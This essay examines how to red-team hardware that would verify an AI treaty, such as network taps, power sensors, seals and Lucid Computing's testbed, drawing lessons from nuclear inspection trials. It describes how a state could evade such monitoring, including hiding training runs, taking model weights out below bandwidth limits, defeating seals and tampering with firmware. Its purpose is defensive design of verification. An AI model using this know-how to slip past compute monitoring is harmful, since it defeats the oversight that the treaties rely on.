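In December 1998 the Defense Department created its first joint cyber command, which eventually became part of US Cyber Command. The exercise was only part of the reason, because a real series of intrusions known as Solar Sunrise exposed the same slow response a few months after it. Still, the exercise is a good example of attackers persuading a government to act on weaknesses it had tolerated.

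The NSA's attack is less useful as a model for a treaty trial. The NSA was working for the government whose networks it attacked, and it had no rival it could cheat by hiding the flaws it found. The team also held back most of its capabilities. This hardly mattered because it succeeded anyway, but a failure would have shown little about how well the networks would withstand a determined state.

The findings also stayed secret for a long time. Martelle discovered that Michael Sare, the retired Navy captain who had led the red team, had made the request that led to the documents' release. More than 20 years after the exercise, Sare was surprised that the government still hadn't declassified everything.

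Banerjee and Aarne would also classify the results of their exercises and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies. They would begin with one or two volunteers, add two or three more in the second year, and perhaps make participation compulsory for large federal contractors in the third. Classifying the results seems sensible within one country, since the government can see them in full and press companies to make repairs. But if one of two rival countries classifies its results, the other learns nothing from them.

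### Giving attackers a reason to report

Each party's team could look for the flaws that would hurt its own side. The verifier's team would search for ways to evade verification, because the verifier would be the one deceived, and the prover's team would search for leaks, because the prover's secrets are at risk. This reverses the usual role-play, in which the side that might cheat practises cheating. The trial would lose some inside knowledge, since the prover knows its own data centres best, but that knowledge is of little use if the prover won't share what it finds.

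This works well if only one country hosts the equipment. If both countries host the same equipment, a trick that would fool American inspectors in China would also fool Chinese inspectors in the United States, so the American team again has a reason to keep it secret. The treaty could use a different system in each country and have each party attack the one the other will host. The American team would look for ways to evade the system meant for Chinese data centres, and could not use its findings at home. This would roughly double the engineering work, and it would fail wherever the two systems share a part, such as the same processor or model of tap.

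A verifier's team looking for evasions might exaggerate small gaps to justify more intrusive inspections, and a prover's team looking for leaks might exaggerate those to justify weaker inspections. Exaggeration is easier to deal with than a team's failure to report attacks it has found, because the organisers can ask a team to perform any attack it claims to have found.

Rewards for disclosure would help persuade students, contestants and commercial laboratories to report the flaws they find. Rewards are unlikely to persuade a government, which can forbid its staff to claim a prize and may value a secret way to cheat far more than any bounty.

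Using several teams that have no contact with each other seems more promising. An agency that keeps a flaw secret then risks another team reporting it, which would make the agency look incompetent or dishonest. Having several teams also strengthens the evidence when none of them reports a flaw. In the made-up example above, if three university groups reported nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall to 18%, almost as low as if one agency that reports everything it finds had reported nothing. But this assumes that whether one group misses a flaw is unrelated to whether the others do. In practice, the groups will have read the same papers and bought similar tools, and all three may miss a flaw that takes an agency's experience to find.

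The teams should hand in their findings at the same time. Otherwise, an agency could wait for the others to report, repeat the flaws they found and withhold the rest. The organisers could also plant a few flaws in the prototypes and see who reports them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar check for the filters that screen an AI model's training data, using samples already known to be malicious. A team that doesn't report a planted flaw either lacks the skill to find it or is withholding it. But an agency that expects this test will report every flaw that someone might have planted and withhold only the strangest ones.

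Someone also has to receive the findings, and neither government will want the other to see them first. An outside body could pass them to the builders, check the repairs and tell both governments at the same time whether a serious flaw is still unfixed. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a similar domestic programme, Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI systems. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War run it. It collects reports, confirms them, removes duplicates and sends them to vendors through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

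A treaty body could take over these working methods, but it couldn't have the same management, because one of the departments that run the clearinghouse is the Department of War, which includes the NSA, an agency that wants to keep flaws secret. Participation in Gold Eagle is also voluntary. Even if a treaty made reporting compulsory, it would be voluntary in practice, because the treaty body couldn't prove that an agency knew about a flaw. The body would also hold working attacks on every monitored data centre, which both governments and many others would want to steal. Deleting each attack once the builders had repaired the flaw and the teams had tested the repair would limit the damage from a theft.

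The parties could also put both governments' specialists in the same laboratory, as rival states have done with nuclear inspection equipment. Each side would see what the other tried, although each would probably bring only methods it was willing to reveal. If an agency demonstrates a break, the prototype should not pass, but an agency's failure to demonstrate one should not count in the prototype's favor. The case for passing it should rest on failed attacks by teams with less to gain from keeping a break secret.

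## How rival states have tested nuclear inspection equipment

Nuclear inspectors faced this kind of distrust long before anyone proposed inspecting AI chips. When a country agrees to dismantle warheads, inspectors may want to confirm that a closed container holds one, but a full measurement would reveal the design. Engineers proposed the information barrier, a device that measures the object, keeps the raw data inside and displays only an agreed answer, such as whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. The inspectors have to trust that answer, and the host has to trust that the device reveals nothing else. A network tap or a recomputation server would have to satisfy both sides in the same way.

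Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, distinguishes authentication from certification. In authentication, the inspectors verify that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it to falsify the results. In certification, which here differs from the commercial kind, the host verifies that the equipment reveals no sensitive information. For AI hardware, authentication would protect the verifier against evasion, and certification would protect the prover against leaks.

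Tolk's authentication procedure starts before the equipment is built. Where they can, the inspectors anonymously buy the parts and the software tools used to build the code, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter. Ideally they buy enough processors and memory chips for the whole life of the agreement, from a single production lot. They take some finished units at random to a laboratory they trust, and often destroy them in testing. They compare the others with a trusted "golden copy" using X-rays and microscopes, read all the source code, and check cryptographically that the installed software matches it. The host tests for radio, sound and cable emissions, and looks for indirect clues, such as a short radiation counting time, which would reveal that the source is strong.

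The two checks interfere with each other. Once the host has certified a device, only people the host trusts may be alone with it. The inspectors can't take the device away for testing after it has measured a real warhead, because it might contain secrets. They must therefore do nearly all their checking beforehand and then rely on seals to show whether the host has opened the device.

Tolk also warns that performance testing cannot find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment work correctly during tests and report falsely in use. A device could give the right answer on a thousand test objects and still be under the host's control. Most of the nuclear trials on record tested accuracy or inspection procedure, and only a few involved anyone trying to cheat.

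### Approval at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It coordinates programmes that develop new inspection equipment, then tests what they produce. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the agency evaluates whether a device meets its specifications, how reliable it is, whether it survives transport and whether inspectors can use it in a nuclear facility. Based on these results, the device moves through several stages of development until the agency fully approves it for routine use.

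A reliable, portable device that meets its specifications could still have a hidden switch. Finding one takes a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists look for ways to defeat the equipment. This is the nuclear field's closest equivalent to a red-team trial, and national laboratories have done many. Argonne National Laboratory's *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessments* (2012) reports that its team had assessed well over 1,000 security and safeguards devices, systems and programmes.

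Tolk wants every party to a warhead agreement to assess the equipment, which avoids an argument about whose laboratory is neutral. But he doesn't say whether the parties must share their findings, and a government that found a way to cheat would have a reason to keep it secret. An AI treaty that copied his rule would also need to specify whether equipment can be used while a serious finding is unresolved.

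### Real and fake bombs, 1967

The most useful precedent is a trial in which Americans played both sides. In the 1960s the United States offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. Both countries would destroy nuclear weapons to supply the uranium. US officials wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn inside American weapons plants, and whether the inspectors could tell that the weapons were real. The Defense Department and the US arms control agency ran the test through a joint programme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* dates to 1963.

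The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports the results of Field Test FT-34. From June to October 1967, teams of military officers with experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry followed 40 real weapons and 32 fakes through four plants, in four identical batches of 18. The teams worked at four levels of access and had to judge whether each item was real or fake. The organisers had built some fakes that they expected inspectors to spot at the second, third or fourth level, and one kind that they expected to pass as real at every level.

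Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, watched every inspection and listed each piece of classified information it exposed. After the test, a panel of experts scored how valuable the information at each level would be to a foreign country.

| Access to the weapon | All calls correct | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Classified items exposed | Value to a foreign country |
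|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only | 48% | 85% | 3% | 34 | 9 |
| Access doors and Geiger counter | 68% | 90% | 40% | 41 | 18 |
| Neutron counter and gamma spectrometer | 75% | 92% | 53% | 60 | 27 |
| X-ray plates | 80% | 95% | 62% | 112 | 97 |

At the lowest level of access, the inspectors scored below the 56% they would have achieved by calling every object real, since 10 of the 18 objects in each batch were real. They did poorly on fakes partly because their instructions required them to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason not to. But they also called 15% of the real weapons fake, which the report attributes partly to guesswork. Greater access clearly helped inspectors tell real weapons from fakes, but larger teams did not do significantly better.

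The gain in accuracy from X-rays was not worth the information they gave away. Compared with the level below, they raised the share of correct calls by five percentage points but more than tripled the value of the information given away. The count of exposed items overstates the difference between levels, because inspectors could learn the same fact in several places; there were 33 different items at the lowest level and 60 at the highest. In a later exercise on paper, weapons-laboratory staff who imagined having full access to the dismantling got every call right, but the panel valued the information this access would give away at 445, more than four times the value for X-rays.

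The trial also tested whether inspectors could detect cheating in the plants' own laboratories, where they analysed uranium and plutonium samples while plant staff secretly swapped materials or altered the equipment. The staff cheated on 187 of 504 sample operations, and the inspectors caught seven, mostly because of a malfunction or a mistake by the laboratory staff. The last team, three professional laboratory scientists, caught none. The staff had had months of practice by then, which may partly explain the result, but it still suggests that expertise is a weak defence when the other side runs the laboratory. The report recommends that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory in any real agreement.

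The report estimates that a host could cheat by making the uranium-235 content of a sample look up to 5% higher than it was, and that skilled analysts would probably notice anything more. Across 60,000 kilograms, though, a 5% overstatement would amount to nearly three tonnes. Detection margins that look small in a laboratory can add up to large quantities across a whole treaty, as they would if a power meter couldn't account for 5% of a country's AI computing.

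Not everyone thought the trial was worth holding. In the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written just after the fieldwork, the commission's staff said they had expected few surprises and had seen no reason to change their minds. They also noted that the government had already decided it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, provided that the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium arrived. If so, the treaty didn't depend on whether inspectors could tell real weapons from fake ones, and the few laboratory results mattered more than the 720 judgments about weapons. Organisers of an AI trial could make the same mistake by testing whether a monitor can recognise training, if the treaty limits the total amount of computing.

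The arms control agency seems to have the better case on the value of the trial. It concluded from the test that planners can't anticipate every problem, and some of the leaks support this. Inspectors worked out classified dimensions by looking at empty shipping containers, which counted as unclassified on their own. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis of the speck revealed a secret. The agency recommended a second full rehearsal in the actual buildings, with the actual types of weapon, before any foreign inspectors arrived.

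The inspectors recorded only 56% of the classified information on view. Soviet inspectors with intelligence training might have noticed more than these officers did, so it was sensible to have specialists count all of it rather than judge leaks by the inspectors' records.

### Measuring together

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. In 1988 they measured each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists brought instruments to the Nevada test site in August and measured an American explosion, and American scientists did the same at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in September. In 1990 the two countries brought the treaty into force with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements.

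The experiment is a good precedent for getting foreign equipment into a secret site and for letting each side watch the other's instruments at work, but a poor one for a red-team trial. It compared ways of measuring an explosion that both governments wanted to measure, so its results can't show how well either method would have worked if the host had tried to make a large explosion look small.

The United Kingdom and Norway have worked on an information barrier since 2007. Although they are allies, Britain must keep its weapons secrets from Norway because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to help a country without nuclear weapons acquire them. Britain and the United States can exchange classified weapons information under a 1958 agreement, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) describes as the basis for their joint work on verification. This exchange allows deeper research, but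 a partner who may see the secrets has less need of a barrier than Norway, which had to work without access to British secrets.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), written by the two countries, describes a portable, battery-powered device they designed together using ordinary commercial electronics. A detector measures gamma rays from a sample, and the device reports only whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. To see which would be easier to authenticate, the two countries wrote one version of the software in a high-level programming language and another in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor runs.

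In 2012 the team tried the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present. The team then improved the analysis and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, to estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample. These were tests of accuracy, and the paper reports no trial in which anyone tried to make the device give a false result or leak information. Norway and the United Kingdom call it a research tool and say using it in a real inspection would be difficult.

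The exercises run by Britain and Norway came closer to an adversarial test. The two countries invented a nuclear state, Torland, and a non-nuclear state, Luvania. Norway played Torland in 2008 and 2009, and the countries swapped roles in 2010 (Reistad 2016, in *Disarmament Verification*). That year, British hosts received Norwegian inspectors at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help.

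The inspectors got very little done. They had no plans of the building and couldn't move around freely, so they couldn't identify routes by which someone might remove material. The hosts wouldn't say how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals or radiation detector would work on them. They also wondered whether the hosts could fake the measurement. Fire and explosives rules cut their time further, and they left without an inspection strategy. Nobody broke any equipment in this exercise, but the inspectors couldn't find out enough about the place where it would be used to know whether to trust it.

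Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the risks authentication must address can change as the parties develop their inspection procedures, so studying the device alone is not enough to determine them. The same applies to a network tap, which a red team might fail to defeat on a laboratory bench but defeat easily in a data centre where inspectors are not allowed to look under the floor. The trial therefore needs to include all the access rules that the treaty would impose.

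Progress has been slow. Joint work began in 2007, but the device did not measure real plutonium until 2012, and it performs only one narrow check. After nine years of the project, Reistad still called the area scientifically unexplored, with few approaches tried and few laboratories able to test them.

### Attacks on seals

Seals have the longest record of deliberate attack in nuclear inspection. A seal only has to show tampering, so an attacker defeats it by opening and reclosing it, or replacing it, without leaving evidence the inspector will notice. Roger Johnston led a team that attacked seals at Los Alamos and later at Argonne.

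An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 seal designs without electronics, some in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The team found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all of them. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported defeating all 94 seals they studied, including electronic ones and some that the US government had developed. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) extended the analysis to 198 more in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*.

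Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. Price was almost no guide to quality, since each extra dollar added less than a second to that time on average. The researchers had expected the expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat, and a government choosing enclosures for AI hardware would probably start with the same assumption.

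These figures are for an attacker who can reach the seal and already knows how to defeat it. In practice, an attacker might also have to get past guards and cameras, and a seal's users could fairly say that they never relied on the seal alone. Under an AI treaty, though, the prover would own the building and employ the guards, so the verifier would have to own the cameras, and someone would have to authenticate them.

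Johnston says in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006) that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard their seals are to defeat. His job was breaking their products, so this is one side of the argument. Still, all 94 seals tested were defeated, so anyone who had been confident in one of them was wrong about what a skilled attacker could do to it.

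Johnston says that no seal is undefeatable, but he doesn't conclude that seals are useless. He says the best choice depends on the adversary, the container, the staff and their training, among other things. The study of 79 seals also found that small, cheap changes could make many of them much better. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommend adversarial vulnerability assessments as a practical way to find both weaknesses and countermeasures. If AI hardware follows the same pattern, the first few months of red-team attacks could be well worth funding, because they would turn up faults that cost little to fix.

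The sealed enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips are more elaborate than most of these seals and might resist tampering much better. But the seal studies are a strong reason to ignore a designer's estimate of how hard an enclosure is to defeat until an outsider has tried, and to test whether ordinary inspectors notice the damage from tampering.

### What carries over to AI hardware

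Baker (2023) finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and test bans had no known major failures. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements through hardware would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame. The preparation includes developing secure, private and affordable ways to check the chips, and starting with a limited system that the parties can extend.

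The record of inspections in general is encouraging, but it offers less evidence about complicated equipment. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations in each category, but this count excludes any that went undetected. Inspections under the missile treaties mostly involved simple measurement with tools such as tape measures, which inspectors have little need to authenticate. Earlier and weaker non-proliferation inspections, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones.

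FT-34 offers the best design to copy. Its organisers varied access, mixed real and fake objects, had staff cheat, and measured evasion and leaks in the same trial. In an AI version, organisers could run both permitted and forbidden work on a cluster and ask the verifier's team to tell them apart, first with a power meter for the whole building, then with one for each rack, then with a network tap and recomputation. At each step, specialists in AI models would record what a spy could have learned. The two governments could then see how much each extra disclosure improves detection. They might find that some measurement, like the X-ray plates, reveals a great deal but catches few extra cheats.

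The result from the plant laboratories also applies to AI chip verification. Recomputation resembles the uranium assay, because in both the verifier analyses a sample to check a claim about the whole. Cankaya's design has each side bring a machine it trusts, which avoids the arrangement in which the inspectors caught seven of 187 evasions. His taps and sensors would still sit in the host's building, so a trial should concentrate on attacks there.

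Tolk's authentication methods suit some AI verification hardware better than others. He wants equipment that is simple, modular, easy to inspect and designed for authentication from the start. A network tap or a power sensor could meet that standard, and inspectors could buy many of its parts anonymously. An AI chip cannot meet it, because it has tens of billions of transistors and its designers had other priorities. The prover also already owns the chip and may share a government with the company that made it. The UK-Norway device only compares one ratio with one threshold, yet its builders wrote two versions of the software to find out which one people could check.

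The number of seals needed is another difficulty. The IAEA says its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, across a system covering more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. If each sealed enclosure held an eight-chip server, the four million chips in Baker and colleagues' estimate would need 500,000 seals, about 18 times as many. Inspectors could check a random sample, but, as with computing records, they would probably miss a few altered machines. Whether a few machines matter depends on how much forbidden computing the treaty can tolerate.

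The hardest difference to get around may be how often chips are replaced. A warhead can stay in service for decades, so a test of the equipment that inspects it remains useful for a long time, and it makes sense to buy one lot of processors for that equipment to last the whole agreement. Chip companies release a new generation every year or two. If a check runs inside the chip, each generation is a new device with new flaws, and a trial as long as the UK-Norway work would end by approving hardware that data centres had already replaced. Taps, external sensors and recomputation rooms needn't change with every generation, although faster links will eventually require new taps, and new chips draw power differently. The slow nuclear approach of joint design, long testing and repeated rehearsal suits this equipment much better than it suits checks inside the chips.

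## What the attackers may see, touch and break

A red team with the circuit diagrams, twenty spare devices and a month in the data centre will find flaws that the same team would miss with one sealed box and an afternoon. A report that the team found nothing therefore means little unless the organisers also publish the trial's rules. Those rules have to cover which claim the team is attacking, which parts of the system are in scope, what the team knows, how many devices it may destroy, how long it has on site, and whether it may target the installers, suppliers and staff.

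### From a claim to an attack

Lucid Computing gives "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period" as an example of a claim its European testbed could examine. A red team needs a more specific goal. Ten minutes of fine-tuning on one chip would make the claim false but wouldn't matter to any government, and an operator could comply with it while generating text to train a forbidden model elsewhere. A usable goal sets an amount of training and a deadline. For example, the team might have to train on 5% of the chips for a week, get the trained model out of the building, and set off no alarm within a month. A team that hides the training but can't get the model out has still found a weakness, so the organisers should record the result of each part separately.

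Which attacks matter also depends on the claim being verified. Amodo lists two other claims that a treaty might need: that the model in use is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations, and that training follows agreed code and data. It adds that some verification tools work for several claims and others for only one. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an operator using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, presumably because the model, the hardware and the power draw would all look normal. He argues that a system that can catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training, if it works by rerunning the computation.

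The organisers would do better to test the claim the treaty will rely on than to start with the hardest one. Success on the hardest claim would cover the easier ones, but a system could fail that test and still be good enough for a treaty that only bans large training runs.

### Where the system begins and ends

Every design relies on something outside it, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is unusually clear about what. The paper assumes that someone is watching the building to make sure all traffic passes through its network tap. It leaves that task to others, along with rerunning recorded work and dealing with data hidden inside legitimate content, such as GPU temperature readings. It also says that the tap only makes it hard to get the results of forbidden computing out. A red team that secretly trained a model and left it on the cluster's disks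 would therefore not have defeated the tap, though a government relying on the tap to detect training would see this as a failure.

These exclusions are reasonable for a paper about one device, but several teams could each test one device and all leave out the same thing. Cankaya's overview of a complete system, for example, leaves out secure installation. Organisers could list every assumption behind each trial and, next to each assumption, name another trial that attacks it. Governments would then know which assumptions nobody had attacked.

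The ordinary parts of the server belong inside the boundary too. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an attack that the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated on an Nvidia platform. The researchers reached the AI model's memory through a supporting chip that helps run the server or the data centre, and changed the model's answers in less than a minute. The attack works only if the attacker is on a network that reaches those chips and certain security settings are off. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory protections can block the attack.

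Those conditions would stop many outsiders, but a prover runs the network and chooses the settings. A trial that tested only the GPU's own protections would miss attacks that use this control. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a malicious CPU passes unlogged instructions to an AI chip that is following the rules.

### How much the attackers should know

Under full-knowledge access, the attackers receive the designs, the source code and sample devices. The main argument for this is that a state would have all of these anyway. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open-source designs for taps and sensors so that the prover can check them for spying functions, which would also give the prover's hackers the plans from the start. AI chip designs are less open, but Baker and colleagues cite reports that much of the leading chips' intellectual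 property has already been stolen. A state could also practise on replicas for as long as it liked. A red team that had to work out the circuits first would spend most of its few months learning what the state already knew.

Open designs may also attract better attackers. One interviewee told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that does "90%" of its red-teaming on open-source hardware, because such hardware is much easier to study and its makers are more willing to change it. This is one anecdote, but a treaty body that kept its designs secret might struggle to interest the academics it most needs.

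The case for secrecy is that openness helps cheats as well as testers. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could use published details to find ways of fooling the checks, especially if the designers haven't had time to make them airtight. They suggest it may be best to vet some details publicly and keep others confidential, so that a cheat also has to worry about checks it doesn't know about.

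They don't say which details to keep secret. The best candidates seem to be details the verifier can easily change after a leak, such as cryptographic keys, the random choice of records to challenge, or the questions in a safety evaluation. A circuit design is a poor candidate, because the verifier would have to rebuild the equipment after a leak. The threshold of a power detector is somewhere in between, because the verifier can change it in minutes, but the prover may be able to work it out again by watching which jobs set off an alarm.

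Secret tests also make leaks harder to catch. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover who knows which tests the verifier will run can predict some of the information that should leave the building and look for anything extra. Without knowing the tests, the prover can still limit how much information leaves, but is less likely to notice if some of it is stolen. They mention running undisclosed checks inside confidential computing and limiting the result to a few bits, but they doubt the security of the processors this would depend on.

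In Cankaya's design, the prover stores the data behind its hashes, so the verifier can recheck old records with newer software. Without anyone having to keep a secret, this leaves a cheat unsure whether a trick that works against today's software will be caught later, which could make the cheat hesitate to rely on it. Rechecking doesn't help with data that never passed through the tap. A trial could imitate this design by keeping the red team's records for six months and screening them again with the tools available by then.

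Organisers can also measure how much a system depends on its secrets by varying what the attackers know, as FT-34 varied inspectors' access to weapons. One team would attack without the confidential details and another, equally skilled, would attack with them. Suppose the first team evades the system in one attempt out of ten and the second in nine. The system's security then depends mostly on secrecy, and one disloyal employee could ruin it by leaking the details. If the second team succeeds only twice in ten attempts, the system could survive a leak. A government needs both results to know which kind of system it has, so trials should give attackers full knowledge as standard and add a test in which the details are withheld.

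### How many devices, and how much time

Attackers use up chips when they attack hardware. Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a 128-bit secret from a small, inexpensive processor with secure boot and a defence against a common kind of electrical attack. The security team Ledger Donjon opened the chip and examined it to find the circuit that controls debugging access. The team then used a laser on an opened chip to restore that access and read the secret. Hackaday guesses that finding the right spot took more than a little trial and error. A team with only one chip would have had little room for mistakes.

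Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working and ruins the device. A team with five devices has a 23% chance of at least one success, and a team with fifty has a 92% chance. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances should improve with each attempt, but they may need the first few devices to see what is inside. Organisers could supply fifty network taps much more easily than fifty AI chips.

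Scanning a chip layer by layer to check that it matches its published design can use up even more chips. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors need several scans of each layer to remove noise, so scanning separate copies to save time could take hundreds of chips. If a trial skips this check, the chip it tests may differ from the published design.

The rules must also define when an attack that ruins the device counts as a success. If inspectors will later examine the equipment, an attack that leaves the chip visibly open has failed, unless it produced something the attackers can use elsewhere. For example, a signing key taken from a destroyed device might let them forge statements from a counterfeit that looks untouched. One sensible rule would let the team destroy devices while practising, but require it to make its final attack on equipment that an inspector will examine afterwards.

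The hidden number in the chip challenge is worth copying in tests for leaks. Organisers could load the cluster with a dummy model containing a random number and ask the team playing the verifier to read it. The result would be clear because organisers could check the team's answer against the number.

Time in the laboratory and time on site need separate limits. A prover can practise for years, but guards and cameras limit how long it can spend alone with the real equipment. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they handle. The realistic opportunity might then be a maintenance visit or the hour after a camera fails. An attack that needs three undisturbed days beside the rack is much less worrying than one that takes four minutes, the average time taken to defeat the seals that Los Alamos tested.

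Separately from its European project, Lucid offers qualified researchers free access to a test cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing what they find. According to Lucid Computing's *ai infra field guide*, they can study cable paths, access controls and maintenance windows there. Lucid doesn't guarantee any GPUs, so the cabinet is better suited to testing installation than to testing whether a training run can be hidden.

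### Installers, suppliers and staff

Cankaya expects that an attacker who can't defeat a correctly installed system may turn to the supply chain, the construction work or physical access to the hardware. He says a complete design must explain how to secure each step of the equipment's life, which his draft doesn't yet do. A trial could cover some of this cheaply. The red team would alter a few devices on their way to the site, and ordinary technicians would then unpack, check and install the whole batch. If the designers did this work instead, the result would apply only to data centres where they also do it.

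Staff are harder to include, because a red team can't ethically bribe or threaten real employees. It could work with volunteers who play corrupt employees and use only the passes and passwords of their normal jobs. The organisers would then learn what one corrupt guard makes possible, and what a guard and a technician could do together. Cankaya suggests that a prover could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other. A trial could test this by having one member of the team play a corrupt inspector.

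The trial's results should include how many people the attack required, because whistleblower programmes offer some protection against an attack that takes forty people at three companies but almost none against one that a technician can carry out alone.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid's European testbed appears to be the most detailed public plan for such a trial. Over 18 months, Lucid intends to fit verification equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, at a research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The institute controls the test plan, and all results will be public. The first round covers three claims: where the computing takes place, how the operator uses the chips, and which model is loaded.

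The evidence comes from several sources. A control module starts before the rest of the server, checks the other components' firmware, signs the power readings and gives the server an identity that auditors can match to a physical location. Trusted execution environments in the CPUs and GPUs attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper, which limits the flow of data, restrict communication and record measurements of the traffic but not its contents. Inside the cluster, a computer that Lucid calls the Assurance Node compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs, applies the agreed policy and issues a receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically linked to the one before, so a missing one should be noticeable.

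This system never keeps the full traffic, so a spy could steal less from it than from a complete recording. But the verifier also can't rerun recorded requests, which it could do in Cankaya's design. Lucid plans to develop recomputation too and have it attacked in its partners' research clusters. Until then, the claim about how the chips are used depends on whether the list of jobs is consistent with the measurements.

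Lucid says that overlapping layers of security keep the system from depending on a single root of trust. This is more convincing for the claim that a job was training or inference, since power and network readings both bear on it, than for the claim about which model ran. The model's identity seems to depend mostly on the trusted execution environments, because two models of the same size and structure would draw similar power and produce similar traffic. An attacker who defeated those environments might be able to lie about the model without tampering with anything else. The Assurance Node is another obvious target, because whoever controls it might be able to issue clean receipts whatever the other devices report.

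The planned attacks cover much of this. The red team will try to get in through debugging connections and replaced firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data by hidden network routes and overwhelm the system with traffic. It will also look for secrets in indirect signals and physically tamper with the equipment. These attacks include both evasion and leaks, so they are broader than most of the power-sensing experiments.

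Lucid doesn't say how many devices the team may destroy, how long it will have on site, or whether suppliers and staff are in scope. Nor does it say whether the attackers will receive the designs in advance, although it plans to publish the architecture as open source, so sharing them should do it little harm. The institute may settle all of this in its own plan. If it doesn't publish those rules too, readers won't be able to tell whether the system withstood the attacks because it was strong or because the trial was short.

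### What the acceptance targets measure

Lucid has four acceptance targets, and a system could meet some of them without resisting an attack.

| Target | What an ordinary test would show | What an attack would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of computing from power draw have at most 10% error on H100 benchmarks | The estimates are accurate for honest work | The error stays small when the operator tries to increase it |
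| The system detects an unauthorised change in the GPUs' location | It notices an open move | It notices a move that someone tries to hide |
| The system detects network traffic above approved limits | It measures traffic correctly | It still does so when the sender disguises or reroutes the data |
| The builders repair all high and critical vulnerabilities found | Nothing, since the target depends on attacks | The attackers were good enough to find what a state would find |

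The 10% target is for ordinary accuracy. A 10% error amounts to 1.6 GPUs on a system of sixteen, but 10,000 on a system of 100,000, and Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale computing. If the errors are random and independent, averaging 100 readings cuts the typical error from 10% to 1%. Averaging doesn't help if the estimate is consistently too low for a certain kind of work, and an attacker will look for that kind of work.

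The chip's designer could create such a bias. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might state false performance figures, which would distort any attempt to account for all the computing. They suggest checking the figures approximately by comparing new chips with known ones. Lucid doesn't say whether its 10% is an average or a maximum. A more useful result for a treaty would be the largest amount of hidden computing, in GPU-hours, that the red team ran while the power readings still matched the list of jobs.

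The location target could measure either accuracy or resistance, depending on who moves the GPUs. Lucid contributes to a standard that uses physical limits to prove which country a chip is in, according to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a description of the company's research projects for a fellowship programme. Since no signal travels faster than light, a device that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. That could reveal a move to another continent, but not to the building next door. It also locates only the device that replies, so a red team should try moving the GPUs while leaving the control module in place. MATS lists the failure modes of location proofs, and what an attacker with physical access can achieve, as possible research projects, so Lucid evidently regards both as open questions.

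For network traffic, the outcome depends almost entirely on the limit, which Lucid doesn't give. An attacker who knows the limit will stay just below it. At one megabit per second, an attacker could send out about 11 gigabytes a day, enough to take a model with 70 billion one-byte weights in a week. At one kilobit per second, roughly the level Cankaya hopes to reach for hidden channels, taking the same model would need nearly 18 years. But one kilobit per second is still about 125 characters of text each second, so an attacker could keep a secretly trained model in the cluster and send out only its answers. A limit strict enough to support a claim about stolen models could therefore be useless for a claim about forbidden use.

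The repair target is the only target that requires an attack, but it measures how diligently the builders fix the flaws it finds. If the red team finds nothing, Lucid meets the target automatically, and a better team makes it harder to meet. The target also covers only CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of product vulnerabilities, so it wouldn't cover a cable that someone ran behind the rack.

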